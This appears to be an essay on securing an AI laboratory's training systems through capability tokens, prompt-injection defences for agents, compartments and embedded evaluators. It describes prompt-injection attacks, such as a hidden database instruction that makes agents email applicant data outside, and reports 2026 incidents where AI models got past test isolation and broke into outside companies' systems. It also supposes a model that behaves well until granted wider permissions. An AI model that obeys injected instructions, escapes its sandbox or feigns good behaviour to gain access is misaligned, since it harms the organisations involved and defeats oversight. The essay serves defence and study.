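*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how ambient authority caused trouble at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records.

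The identity check worked as designed. The operating system recognised the compiler, which had permission to write there. The user had no such permission, but the compiler used its own on the user's behalf. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and couldn't keep them separate.

The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A list of forbidden names would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare let a program choose between its own authority and its user's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user who had no capability for the billing records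 couldn't pass one to the compiler.

The invented laboratory could easily build a deputy like this. Suppose a conversion service shrinks checkpoints for experiments and can read the whole checkpoint store because all 300 specialists use it. A specialist who isn't allowed to see the next model asks the service to convert one of its checkpoints and save the result in her folder. The store verifies the service's identity and supplies the file. Engineers could make the service check her permissions first, but they would have to get this right in every such service and for every file a request mentions. If she had to supply her own capability for the checkpoint, the request would fail without any extra check.

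### Three tokens for a fine-tuning job

Dennis and Van Horn relied on the computer's supervisor program to guard the lists. In a cluster, capabilities have to travel between machines, so they need cryptographic protection. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token of this kind, mostly at Google. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a short code that protects them. The service that owns the data holds a secret key K and calculates

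σ₀ = MAC(K, id)

σᵢ = MAC(σᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

where id is the identifier, cᵢ is the i-th caveat, and MAC is a function whose output nobody can calculate without the key. The macaroon carries only the last σ. Its holder can add a caveat by using that code as the key for the next one. Removing a caveat would require the previous code, which the holder can't work out. The service recalculates the whole chain from K and then checks each caveat against the request.

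Suppose an engineer submits a six-hour fine-tuning job at noon. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, has broad macaroons for the laboratory's storage. It adds caveats to make three narrow ones:

| Token | Permitted action | Other caveats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | Read one named dataset | Before 18:00, from this job's machines |
| Starting point | Read one named checkpoint | Before 18:00, from this job's machines |
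| Result | Write one new checkpoint of up to 1,000 GB | Before 18:00, from this job's machines |

If the job starts a helper to clean part of the dataset, it can copy the first token, add caveats that limit the copy to that part and to the next 20 minutes, and pass the copy to the helper. Neither program has to contact the scheduler or edit an access list.

A job that crashes in its fourth hour has to resume from its own saved work, so the third token should also let it read the file it is writing. The starting checkpoint loads in 20 seconds, so the second token could expire after a few minutes, and the scheduler could issue another if the job restarts.

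### What a hijacked job can do

Suppose a file in the dataset exploits a flaw in the loading software and gives an attacker control of the job.

| | Under the engineer's account and an access list | With the three tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoints it can read | Every one the engineer can read, perhaps all 1,440 from a training run | One, plus its own result |
| Datasets it can read | Every one she can read | One |
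| What it can damage | Her team's checkpoints and other jobs | The new checkpoint |
| How long access lasts | Until someone notices and closes the account | Until 18:00 at the latest |

The tokens help much more against sabotage than against theft. An attacker who can read even one checkpoint has what most thieves want, so the laboratory still depends on the weight enclave's egress limit. The attacker can also train a hidden behaviour into the new checkpoint, so the laboratory should test it before letting any other job use it.

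The table also slightly understates what access lists can do. The laboratory could create a separate account for each job and give it the same three permissions, which would limit the damage just as well. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program separately, because administrators would have had to keep track of too many names. Software now keeps track of these names. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes SPIFFE and SPIRE, which give each running program a cryptographic identity and renew it automatically.

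Jerry Leichter, whom Frantz (2015) quoted in a mailing-list reply, felt that *Capability Myths Demolished* "cheats a bit" by answering complaints about capabilities with extensions to the model. A fair comparison should also count extensions to access lists. Even then, capabilities are better at letting the job pass part of its permission to a helper and at keeping shared services from becoming confused deputies.

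### AI agents as deputies

An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it takes instructions in ordinary language and reads web pages, emails and files that strangers may have written. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such text and the agent follows them. Agents often have all their user's permissions, an arrangement Valente and Zalewski also call ambient authority.

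Common software for building agents does little about this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none automatically checks whether the values in a particular call are acceptable. An agent with a refund tool might therefore send a refund to an attacker's account. (The title's "capability gates" are these menus of tools, not tokens.) In a related test of 27 models, cheaper models attempted the attacker's action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the leading ones. Laboratories that use cheap models for bulk work may therefore be more exposed, though results varied widely within both groups.

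### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program to carry out the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return in variables, which the privileged model never sees.
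3. If a step requires someone to understand untrusted text, such as summarising a document, the program sends the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this against a security policy before each tool call.

CaMeL uses the term "capabilities" for the labels in the fourth step, although they are attached to pieces of data and are not tokens that a program presents. If the user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to Julie, hostile text in the notes can spoil the summary but can't add a step that emails it to someone else. The policy guards against attacks that change a value within an approved step, such as the address the summary is sent to.

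In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, including Shumailov, measured how well CaMeL works when several agents cooperate. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, by dividing its tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator. Across five models and 949 attacked versions of the tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it.

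On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool to get reasonable results.

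The attacks that still succeeded all passed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of some job applicants' details. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their programs, but the orchestrator put the summary into its written request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its privileged model added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any group of two or more such agents is vulnerable to this kind of attack on some request if even one tool returns untrusted data.

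The repaired design, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it, and its task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was only 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's. With the strongest models, the gap was less than one point.

This is good evidence for keeping instructions and data apart, but the benchmark is becoming too easy to measure the benefit. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, though other researchers have broken every leading model they tested with attacks that adapt to the defence. The experiments also used no security policies, so they don't show how well CaMeL stops an attacker who changes a value but not the steps.

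### Limiting what an agent can do

Two other systems from 2026 let the agent read hostile text but then limit what it can do. This approach restricts the model's planning less than CaMeL does.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system that limits the permissions of coding agents. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call uses the developer's request and the list of file names to predict which permissions the task needs. Ordinary software sets the predicted permissions as a fixed limit and gives each sub-agent only some of them. If a sabotaged test prints an official-looking instruction to replace a signing key in the source code, the sub-agent that runs the tests will read the instruction but can't follow it, because only another sub-agent can edit the code.

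In trials on five Python repair tasks, the injected action ran in 3 of 75 attempts with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 under the three alternatives. CapScope completed 68 repairs, against 68 to 72 for the others, so the protection had little effect on how many repairs were completed. Its main weakness is that a permitted command can run unchecked code. For example, running the tests executes the project's own files, which can do whatever the operating system allows.

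*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a fresh token for each tool call. In its banking example, the token to send money works once and expires after 30 seconds. The system also checks where important values came from. It accepts a payment recipient whom the user named and rejects one who appears only in an untrusted document. On the original AgentDojo benchmark, the success rate of attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% on GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero on GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4.

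These results come from a single run of each test, with attackers who didn't adapt. Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o used a value or a source that the policy left unprotected. Others were meant only to produce a misleading written answer, which no check on tools would stop. AgentCap therefore protects only what its policy covers. CaMeL, by contrast, fixes the sequence of steps even without a policy.

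### Revocation, theft and auditing

A program can take back a capability it has given to another program if it grants access through a forwarder. Instead of giving Bob direct access to a file, Alice gives him access to a small program that passes on his requests and that she can switch off. Switching it off also cuts off anyone Bob has shared his access with. Miller and colleagues used forwarders to answer critics' long-standing objection that capabilities can't be taken back.

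They also conceded that the objection is correct for capabilities that work like copyable keys, as is the objection that such capabilities spread without control. Macaroons and AgentCap's tokens are strings of data that anyone can copy, so both objections are stronger in a cluster than inside most capability operating systems, which keep capabilities separate from ordinary data.

The simplest remedy is to give tokens a short lifetime. The scheduler could issue tokens that last ten minutes and renew them 35 times during the six-hour job. If someone cancels the job, the renewals stop and the last tokens expire within ten minutes. Birgisson and colleagues list other methods, including a central record of revoked tokens, which works faster but requires every service to consult it. None of these methods can recover data that has already been copied, so revocation mostly helps to stop continuing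 damage.

A stolen token is dangerous if it works from anywhere, as the labelling contractors' API key apparently did in April 2026. A caveat can tie a macaroon to a network address or, better, to a cryptographic key that stays on the client's machine. An agent's token should also stay out of the text the model reads. CapScope stores permissions outside the model's context, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal or change them.

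How hard a token is to forge depends on its cryptography. AgentCap signs its tokens with Ed25519, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, the type that Valsorda suspects is broken or badly weakened. Macaroons avoid this problem because they use only symmetric cryptography. But only a service with the root key can verify them, and anyone with that key can also create them, so each of the laboratory's ten sites should have its own root key.

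Auditing is harder with capabilities than with an access list, which shows an auditor who can read a checkpoint. With capabilities, access depends on who holds tokens, and a job may have passed one on without any record of the transfer. A macaroon also shows which caveats were added but not who added them. AgentCap makes delegation easier to trace because each agent signs what it delegates and each token references the log entry for the decision to issue it. With macaroons, the laboratory could add a caveat that requires fresh proof from a logging service, so that a request succeeds only if the service has recorded it. An auditor could then see who read the checkpoint, but still not everyone who could have read it.

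### The work of writing narrow grants

If each of the 300 specialists submits ten jobs a day, the laboratory needs 9,000 tokens a day for them, three for each job. Nobody has to write these by hand. An engineer who submits a fine-tuning job already names the dataset, the starting checkpoint and the place for the result, so the scheduler can use these details to fill in a template. Someone still has to write a template for each kind of job and change it when the work changes.

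Narrow permissions are harder to set for agents because nobody knows in advance what an open-ended task will require. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a policy by hand for each type of work, and even small policies contained mistakes. In one with only eight permissions, their checking software found two contradictory rules that prevented any agent from ever deleting a customer record. Checking can catch such mistakes before deployment, but larger policies will contain more of them.

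A model could write the policies instead. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared their AgentCap system with Progent, in which a model generates a policy for each task. Both stopped about the same share of attacks on GPT-4o, but AgentCap completed 78% of ordinary tasks and Progent only 68%, because Progent's policies often blocked values that the model hadn't anticipated. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model, even indirectly, because an attacker who can mislead the model could then widen the policy.

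Mellafe Zuvic's rule is too strict for routine coding, because CapScope's model drafts the permissions before it has read anything an attacker is likely to have written, apart from file names, and ordinary software then freezes them. But the rule is right for the checkpoint store. The laboratory's staff should write the maximum permissions themselves, and a model should only be able to propose narrower ones.

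### What the cluster would need

Tokens achieve little if a program can still get the same file another way. If the fine-tuning job also runs under the engineer's account, and the storage system accepts that account, a hijacked job can use the account instead of its tokens. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about tools, which must use only system facilities that check capabilities. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both.

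The scheduler therefore has to issue and renew tokens, and the storage system has to require them and stop accepting accounts. An agreed token format would make both changes easier. In a talk on macaroons, Madden (2024) listed the lack of a standard as one reason not to use them and described the most common software library as quirky and not widely liked.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, MCP's rules cover access to a server but not the purpose of each call or the source of the call's values. AgentCap checks both in a layer between the agent and the server, so the tools themselves don't need to change.

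On each machine, the operating system decides whether one program can interfere with another. KeyKOS, which Hardy helped to build, and seL4 are operating systems based on capabilities (Habitat Chronicles, 2017). In seL4, a program can use memory or a device only through a capability, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) published a mathematical verification of its kernel, the small core that controls everything else. AI training software is built for Linux and its accelerator drivers, so moving a whole cluster to seL4 would take a huge amount of work. The laboratory could use seL4 first for small programs that rarely change, such as the key service or the software that enforces the egress limit.

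CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor. Each pointer, the value a program uses to find something in memory, carries limits on which memory the program can access through it and what the program can do there. The hardware enforces these limits and prevents software from forging pointers. This could stop many attacks like the one on the dataset loader, where a malformed file makes a program write outside the memory meant for it. However, mainstream server processors don't support CHERI, and developers have to recompile and sometimes modify their software to use it.

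Neither system protects accelerator memory, which holds the weights during training. If two jobs share an accelerator and one can read the other's memory, narrow storage tokens won't keep their data apart. Remote direct memory access causes a similar problem between machines, which is another reason to give each job its own network segment. Until accelerators can enforce fine-grained permissions themselves, the laboratory should assign each one to a single job at a time and clear its memory between jobs.

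### Combining capabilities with zero trust

Zero trust is good at deciding whether someone should get a permission, and capabilities are good at controlling what happens to it afterwards. In the previous example, the engineer who read the day-39 checkpoint received a credential limited to one machine, one file and one hour, which is almost a capability. It would be one if the checkpoint store granted access based on the credential itself and the research machine could pass a narrower version to a helper.

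When the engineer submitted the fine-tuning job, the policy engine would check her, her laptop and her project. The scheduler would then issue the three tokens and tie them to machines that have passed attestation. Each time the job opened a file, the storage system would check the token and the machine without querying the policy engine again. Token checks are fast enough to run at every file access. AgentCap's checks each took less than 0.2 milliseconds, even for a token with three levels of delegation.

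The laboratory can also put a zero-trust check inside a token. In the design by Birgisson and colleagues, a caveat can require proof from another service, and that proof can expire within seconds or minutes. A token for the next model's checkpoints could require proof, no more than five minutes old, that the engineer still works on the project and that nobody has reported her laptop stolen. The token would stop working soon after either fact changed, even if a thief had copied it. But it would also stop working if the policy engine failed, so the laboratory should reserve this caveat for its most sensitive files.

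*Delegation Without Trust* describes each of the main parts as mature, including workload identities, login standards and tokens that holders can narrow. It is still unclear whether they work together well enough to control untrusted agents. The laboratory should start by issuing narrowable tokens to training jobs, whose needs it can list in advance, and to agents for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a checkpoint.

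## Opening training systems to researchers, customers and AI agents

Narrow tokens suit jobs whose needs are known in advance, but much of the work that improves a model is less predictable. Researchers, some customers and a growing number of AI agents have to change the model or run new code beside it, and they often don't know what they will need even a few hours ahead.

### Why research resists narrow permissions

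Suppose the error in one of the invented laboratory's training runs jumps. The cause might be a bad batch of data, a failing chip or yesterday's change to the code. A researcher compares checkpoints, reads the data from the hours before the jump, checks particular servers' records, and reruns a few steps with one setting changed. Each result determines what she needs to see next. If each step needed a new permission that took 20 minutes to get, a 15-step search would include five hours of waiting, while thousands of accelerators stood idle or went on training a broken model.

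Code is harder to control than data. A list of approved programs works when software changes slowly, but a researcher may rewrite an experiment several times an hour. Scientific supercomputing centers had this problem long before AI laboratories did. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata et al., 2025), a NIST draft written with staff from national laboratories, NASA and universities, acknowledges that such a list may be impractical where users write their own software. It also notes that making users log in again after a set time can interrupt debugging or leave a job hanging, so operators often set that time to infinity.

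Exceptions like these are reasonable for a climate simulation but risky on a system that also stores 1,000 GB of secret weights. An AI laboratory has to let its researchers work freely in most of the system and enforce strict controls in a small part of it.

### Two approvers and temporary access

Two-person approval is practical only for rare actions. If 300 specialists each change their code 20 times a day, and a colleague spends five minutes checking each change, the checking takes 500 hours a day, the full working time of about 62 people. If the laboratory requires approval only for opening the weights directly, and this happens 30 times a day, the checking takes two and a half hours a day.

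Requiring approval protects the weights because a dishonest specialist needs an accomplice, but this depends on how the approver is chosen. Suppose three of the 300 specialists are working together. If one of them can choose her approver, she will choose one of the other two. If software picks at random from her 299 colleagues, the chance of getting an accomplice is under 1%, but most of those colleagues won't understand her project and may approve out of politeness. The 20 who do understand it would check her request better, but if both accomplices are among them, the chance of picking one rises to 10%.

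Temporary access reduces the number of accounts worth stealing at any moment. With permanent access, all 300 accounts are useful to an intruder for all 168 hours of the week. If each specialist has direct access for only the two hours a week they need it, an intruder who takes over an account at a random time has about a 1% chance of finding that access active. The intruder can still wait for those two hours, so the laboratory has to monitor activity during them.

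The laboratory could give the researcher with the broken training run one broad, eight-hour permission instead of 15 narrow ones. With a single approval, she could read everything connected with that run from inside the weight enclave, but she could not take any of it out. The laboratory would record everything she did there.

### Results without the weights

Many experiments require results calculated from a model's weights but not access to the weights themselves. A researcher could ask how the model's answers change when certain internal values are set to zero, and a research interface could run the calculation inside the enclave and return a graph. This would suit much interpretability research, but it would be little help in developing new training methods, because that requires changing the training code.

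An interface can also leak weights if it returns too much detail. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

y = Wx

Someone who can choose *x* and see *y* exactly can get one column of *W* by setting one entry of *x* to 1 and the rest to 0. If *x* has *d* entries, *d* requests return all *d*² weights. The responses contain as much data as the matrix itself, so limiting how much the interface returns slows the theft just as an egress limit does. If each specialist can receive 100 MB a day, one person would need 10,000 days to collect the laboratory's weights. All 300 acting together, or one intruder with all their accounts, would need 33 days.

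Researchers can train a 10 GB model outside the enclave and change its code as often as they like, because it is 1% of the size of the laboratory's main model and worth far less to a thief. Only ideas that work on the small model are tried on the large one, after someone reviews the code. This will exclude some good ideas, because certain abilities appear only in large models. Tests on a single accelerator also won't reveal faults that arise when thousands work together.

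Restricting outsiders to small models protects the weights of larger ones, but the code that trains the small models may contain the same secret methods as the code for the next big model.

### RAND's study of research methods

Methods are worth stealing because they can improve every model a thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips and engineers to use them. Stolen weights provide only one working model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

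The RAND team found 44 attack vectors, six more than in its study of model weights. The new ones include drawing secrets out of people in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and hiring or questioning former employees. Others on the list, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, seemed feasible even for amateurs because they depend on the defender's mistakes.

The main defence is to divide people, documents and machines into compartments, so that a person or computer in one has no access to the secrets of the others. The five levels make this division progressively stricter:

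| Level | How the organisation separates its methods | Other measures added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No formal separation | Private AI systems for internal tests, detection of intruders |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Exit procedures for departing staff, security training |
| 3 | Named compartments, each with its own list of members and confidentiality agreement | Temporary privileged access, no personal devices for research, monitoring of unusual behaviour |
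| 4 | Encryption between compartments, enforced by the operating system | Two-person or team access to the most sensitive methods, isolated networks, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
| 5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments | Government-style clearance, no remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

At level 4, staff would have to report certain relationships, submit publications for review, be screened when they leave secure rooms and take holidays. The holidays help to expose anyone whose scheme needs constant attention. Staff could work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. At level 5, an organisation would follow its rules even if they stopped it from repairing a broken system. Special buildings, cleared staff and separate suppliers for each compartment could take years to arrange, and some of this might need government help.

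Strict compartments also interfere with research. If a laboratory put its specialists into six compartments of 50, a spy in one would learn only part of what it knows. But a new way of preparing data might work only with a particular model design, and nobody would discover this if the people working on data couldn't talk to the people working on model design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise this as a particular difficulty at level 5.

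The study draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. They agreed strongly about compartments and the danger from insiders, but disagreed about whether the higher levels are worth their cost. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielding essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted these measures were necessary or cost-effective. People who have spent their careers defending against foreign intelligence services probably know more about what those services can do, but they may also be used to working for organisations that don't have to compete for staff.

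The laboratory should aim to protect the methods behind its next model at level 3 and the rest at level 2. Some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them, so restricting anyone's travel to protect them makes little sense.

### Shared research computing

Universities and public laboratories run clusters for many people whose laptops they don't control. In May 2020, attackers moved from one of these clusters to another across Europe. They used logins stolen from academic users to hit nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres, according to *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

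Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, describes the attack as seen from the University of Bath, where he led the response. Bath's cluster had 400 users, half of them students. Researchers often logged in with SSH keys, a pair of files that replaces a password. The private key stays on the user's machine. Users are supposed to protect it with a passphrase but can leave the passphrase blank, and the cluster's administrators can't tell who has done so. Users' accounts contain files that list the other systems they connect to, and active researchers collect accounts on as many clusters as they can. An intruder in one account could therefore identify other systems to target and perhaps take the private key as well.

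The University of Bath took its cluster offline on 13 May and restored it nine days later. The intruders had at some point gained administrator access. The university's mail system had marked the response team's messages as spam, and better-connected centres had not shared everything they knew. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Miners Take Out Supercomputers Working on #COVID19* reported that the operators of ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, had to replace every password and SSH key.

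The motive is still in dispute. A response team for European academic computing said the attackers wanted processing power to mine cryptocurrency, according to an advisory quoted in Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*. Davenport suspects the mining was meant to hide another purpose. At the time he had no evidence of whether the intruders had taken anything, and he says the public research community still doesn't know which flaw gave them administrator access.

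Davenport concludes that SSH keys suited a world in which the enemies were outside. The NIST draft partly addresses this problem by requiring a second proof of identity on entry, which would probably have stopped attackers from using a stolen key to move between centres. Once inside, users can move between machines without proving their identity again, but they can run jobs only on the machines the scheduler assigns them. They can read files but not log in to the storage servers, and they can't enter the management zone. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May.

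These limits allow unplanned research while protecting the systems that control everything else. They work less well against an attacker who knows an unpatched flaw. Bath updated its cluster only about once a year because jobs could run for a week and emptying the machine took at least that long. A laboratory that did the same would give intruders months to exploit a published flaw, so it should update a few machines at a time as their jobs finish.

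Bath also had a policy of keeping sensitive data off the cluster, which probably prevented worse harm. National AI research programmes, such as those in the United States and Britain, give academics access to large clusters after reviewing their proposals, but an applicant with a good proposal may still have an insecure laptop. If the invented laboratory works with academics on a shared cluster, it should send them small models and keep its main model on its own systems.

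### Customers who train the model

Some customers want to fine-tune the laboratory's model on their own documents. The safest arrangement is for customers to supply data and choose a few settings while the laboratory runs its own training code. They never run a program beside the weights. The laboratory can also avoid making a full copy of the model for each customer. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, it trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, and uses

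W + AB

where *A* has *r* columns and *B* has *r* rows. This adds 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². With *d* at 10,000 and *r* at 16, the addition is 0.32% of the size of the original, or about 3 GB for the whole model. Many customers can then share one copy of the main weights. But if a fault in the software attached one customer's addition to another's request, it could reveal private data. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so the laboratory should test each addition before anyone uses it.

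Customers who run their own code pose a greater risk to others sharing the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that data centres may divide one accelerator between several customers to keep it busy. If nobody clears the accelerator's memory after a job, they write, the next customer may be able to read what remains. Researchers have also shown that a program can corrupt nearby memory on a GPU by using its own memory in a particular way, which can badly damage a model's accuracy. Guo and Tomlinson also describe attacks that infer secrets from the way shared hardware behaves, or break out of the software container meant to confine a customer's program.

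Clearing the memory, which the NIST overlay recommends, removes only the first of these risks. The others depend on what the customers share:

| Arrangement | What customers still share | Suitable for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several customers on one accelerator | Its memory and circuits, at the same time | Jobs from one organisation |
| One accelerator each | The server's processor, memory and operating system | Low-risk customers |
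| One server each | The network and storage, and the firmware left behind for the next customer | Customers with their own code or sensitive data |

Giving each customer a whole server wastes capacity when jobs are small. The laboratory's main model needs at least eight accelerators, which fill a typical server, so separating customers wastes little capacity for jobs that use it. The laboratory should never put customers' code on servers that hold its model weights.

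### Outside evaluators

Evaluators who test a model for dangerous behaviour used to get access to it shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may have used the model internally for months. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't assess by testing the model alone. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it benefits from the conclusion, but the argument is sound because a model can do damage inside a company long before the public can use it.

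Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, employee-like access in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence about its safety work would help malicious people or competitors if it were public. Evaluators can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the evaluators' conclusions.

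OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each has an agreed scope and a secure place to work on site. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

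Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but says they fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The shortfall matters because an evaluator who notices something odd outside the agreed scope has to ask the company for permission to look at it, and narrow permissions hinder researchers in the same way.

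Security is a fairly weak reason to refuse broader access. Six evaluators would add 2% to the hypothetical laboratory's 300 specialists, and would follow the same rules for laptops, logs and enclaves. They need broad read access but seldom need to change anything, and they have no more reason than other staff to copy the weights.

The case for redactions is stronger because a research method can fit into a few sentences, so a careless report could reveal something the laboratory spends a great deal to protect. But a company could also use redactions to remove embarrassing evidence. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which gives readers some protection. The laboratory should also let evaluators state how much it removed and whether the missing evidence supported their conclusions.

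### AI agents and the test incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from several companies reached real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company later said four services were affected in all (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). Anthropic had reported four incidents of its own by September. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

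The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI call for different fixes. Anthropic traced its incidents to a misconfiguration that left its tests without the isolation its staff relied on. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it also faulted the models for discounting signs that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. An automatic check that no outside address is reachable could stop a misconfigured test before it starts. The same check might have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, where network restrictions were in place but the models got past them.

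Security specialists who spoke to Alspach therefore want a true air gap for tests of the models that are best at hacking. Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture said that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore". Another specialist works for a company that offers secure test environments, but the advice is still sound. A test of hacking ability has no customers to serve and can use imitation targets, so an air gap hinders it relatively little. The laboratory should use one as soon as a model in training might have such abilities, since Apollo points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than the usual pre-release tests.

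Agents that help with everyday research can't all work behind an air gap. They need code, data and accelerators, and they may work for people in different compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code could reveal one compartment's secrets to a user in another. An agent should therefore have only the permissions that both its user and its task justify:

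P = U ∩ T

where *U* is the set of things the user may do, *T* is the set of things the task requires, and ∩ means what the two have in common. If the laboratory ignores *T*, a hijacked agent can do everything its user can. If it ignores *U*, the agent becomes a confused deputy that fetches files its user isn't allowed to see.

The table gives a reasonable starting point for a research agent at the laboratory:

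| Action | At first | After a good record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading code and documents | One project | Other projects its user works on |
| Running experiments | Small models, with no Internet access | The large model, through the research interface |
| Using accelerators | A fixed number of hours | A larger number |
| Starting other agents | Only with some of its own permissions and hours | The same |
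| Deleting files or jobs | Only its own | Others' if a person approves |
| Releasing a model to customers | Never | Never without a person's approval |

The last row follows Guo and Tomlinson, who want a person to give final approval for critical actions such as deploying a model. If people had to approve every action, they would soon stop reading the requests, so it is better to make mistakes reversible where possible. For example, if the storage system keeps deleted files for a week, an agent can delete its leftover files without approval.

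A clean record is limited evidence that an agent can be trusted with wider permissions. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without breaking a rule, its true violation rate on similar tasks is probably below 0.1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n* after *n* clean attempts. But tasks with wider permissions aren't similar, and a model that could use those permissions for goals of its own would have a reason to behave well until it got them. The laboratory should therefore widen access one row at a time, keep the enclave's limits in place throughout, and start again from the first column whenever it replaces the model behind the agent.

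## Testing whether the architecture works

A clean record is weak evidence that a security design is good, just as it is weak evidence that an agent is trustworthy. A laboratory that has never noticed a theft may have good defences or poor detection. Better evidence, from weakest to strongest, includes documents, configuration audits, trial thefts by hired attackers, continuous measurement, and mathematical proof. This ranking holds for a single claim, such as that no copy of the model sends out more than 2 GB a day. It is less useful for a whole design, because a document can describe all ten of the hypothetical laboratory's sites, while a proof may cover only one small program.

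### Documents and audits

Policies, network diagrams and published reports show what the designers intended, but not whether the staff followed the plan. Reading them can still catch some mistakes before anyone buys a server, such as a plan that puts the key service and the office email under one administrator account.

Outsiders also see only part of the plan. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on its model weights, including two-person approval, a list of permitted programs and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. ai.rud.is points out that the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Anthropic has good reason to redact them because they would help an attacker, but readers can't tell, for example, whether the two-person rule has an exception.

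A configuration audit compares the settings on real machines with the intended ones. It would have caught the eleven-month gap in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors, and could have done so on the first day. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so people reviewing those records saw no sign of the problem.

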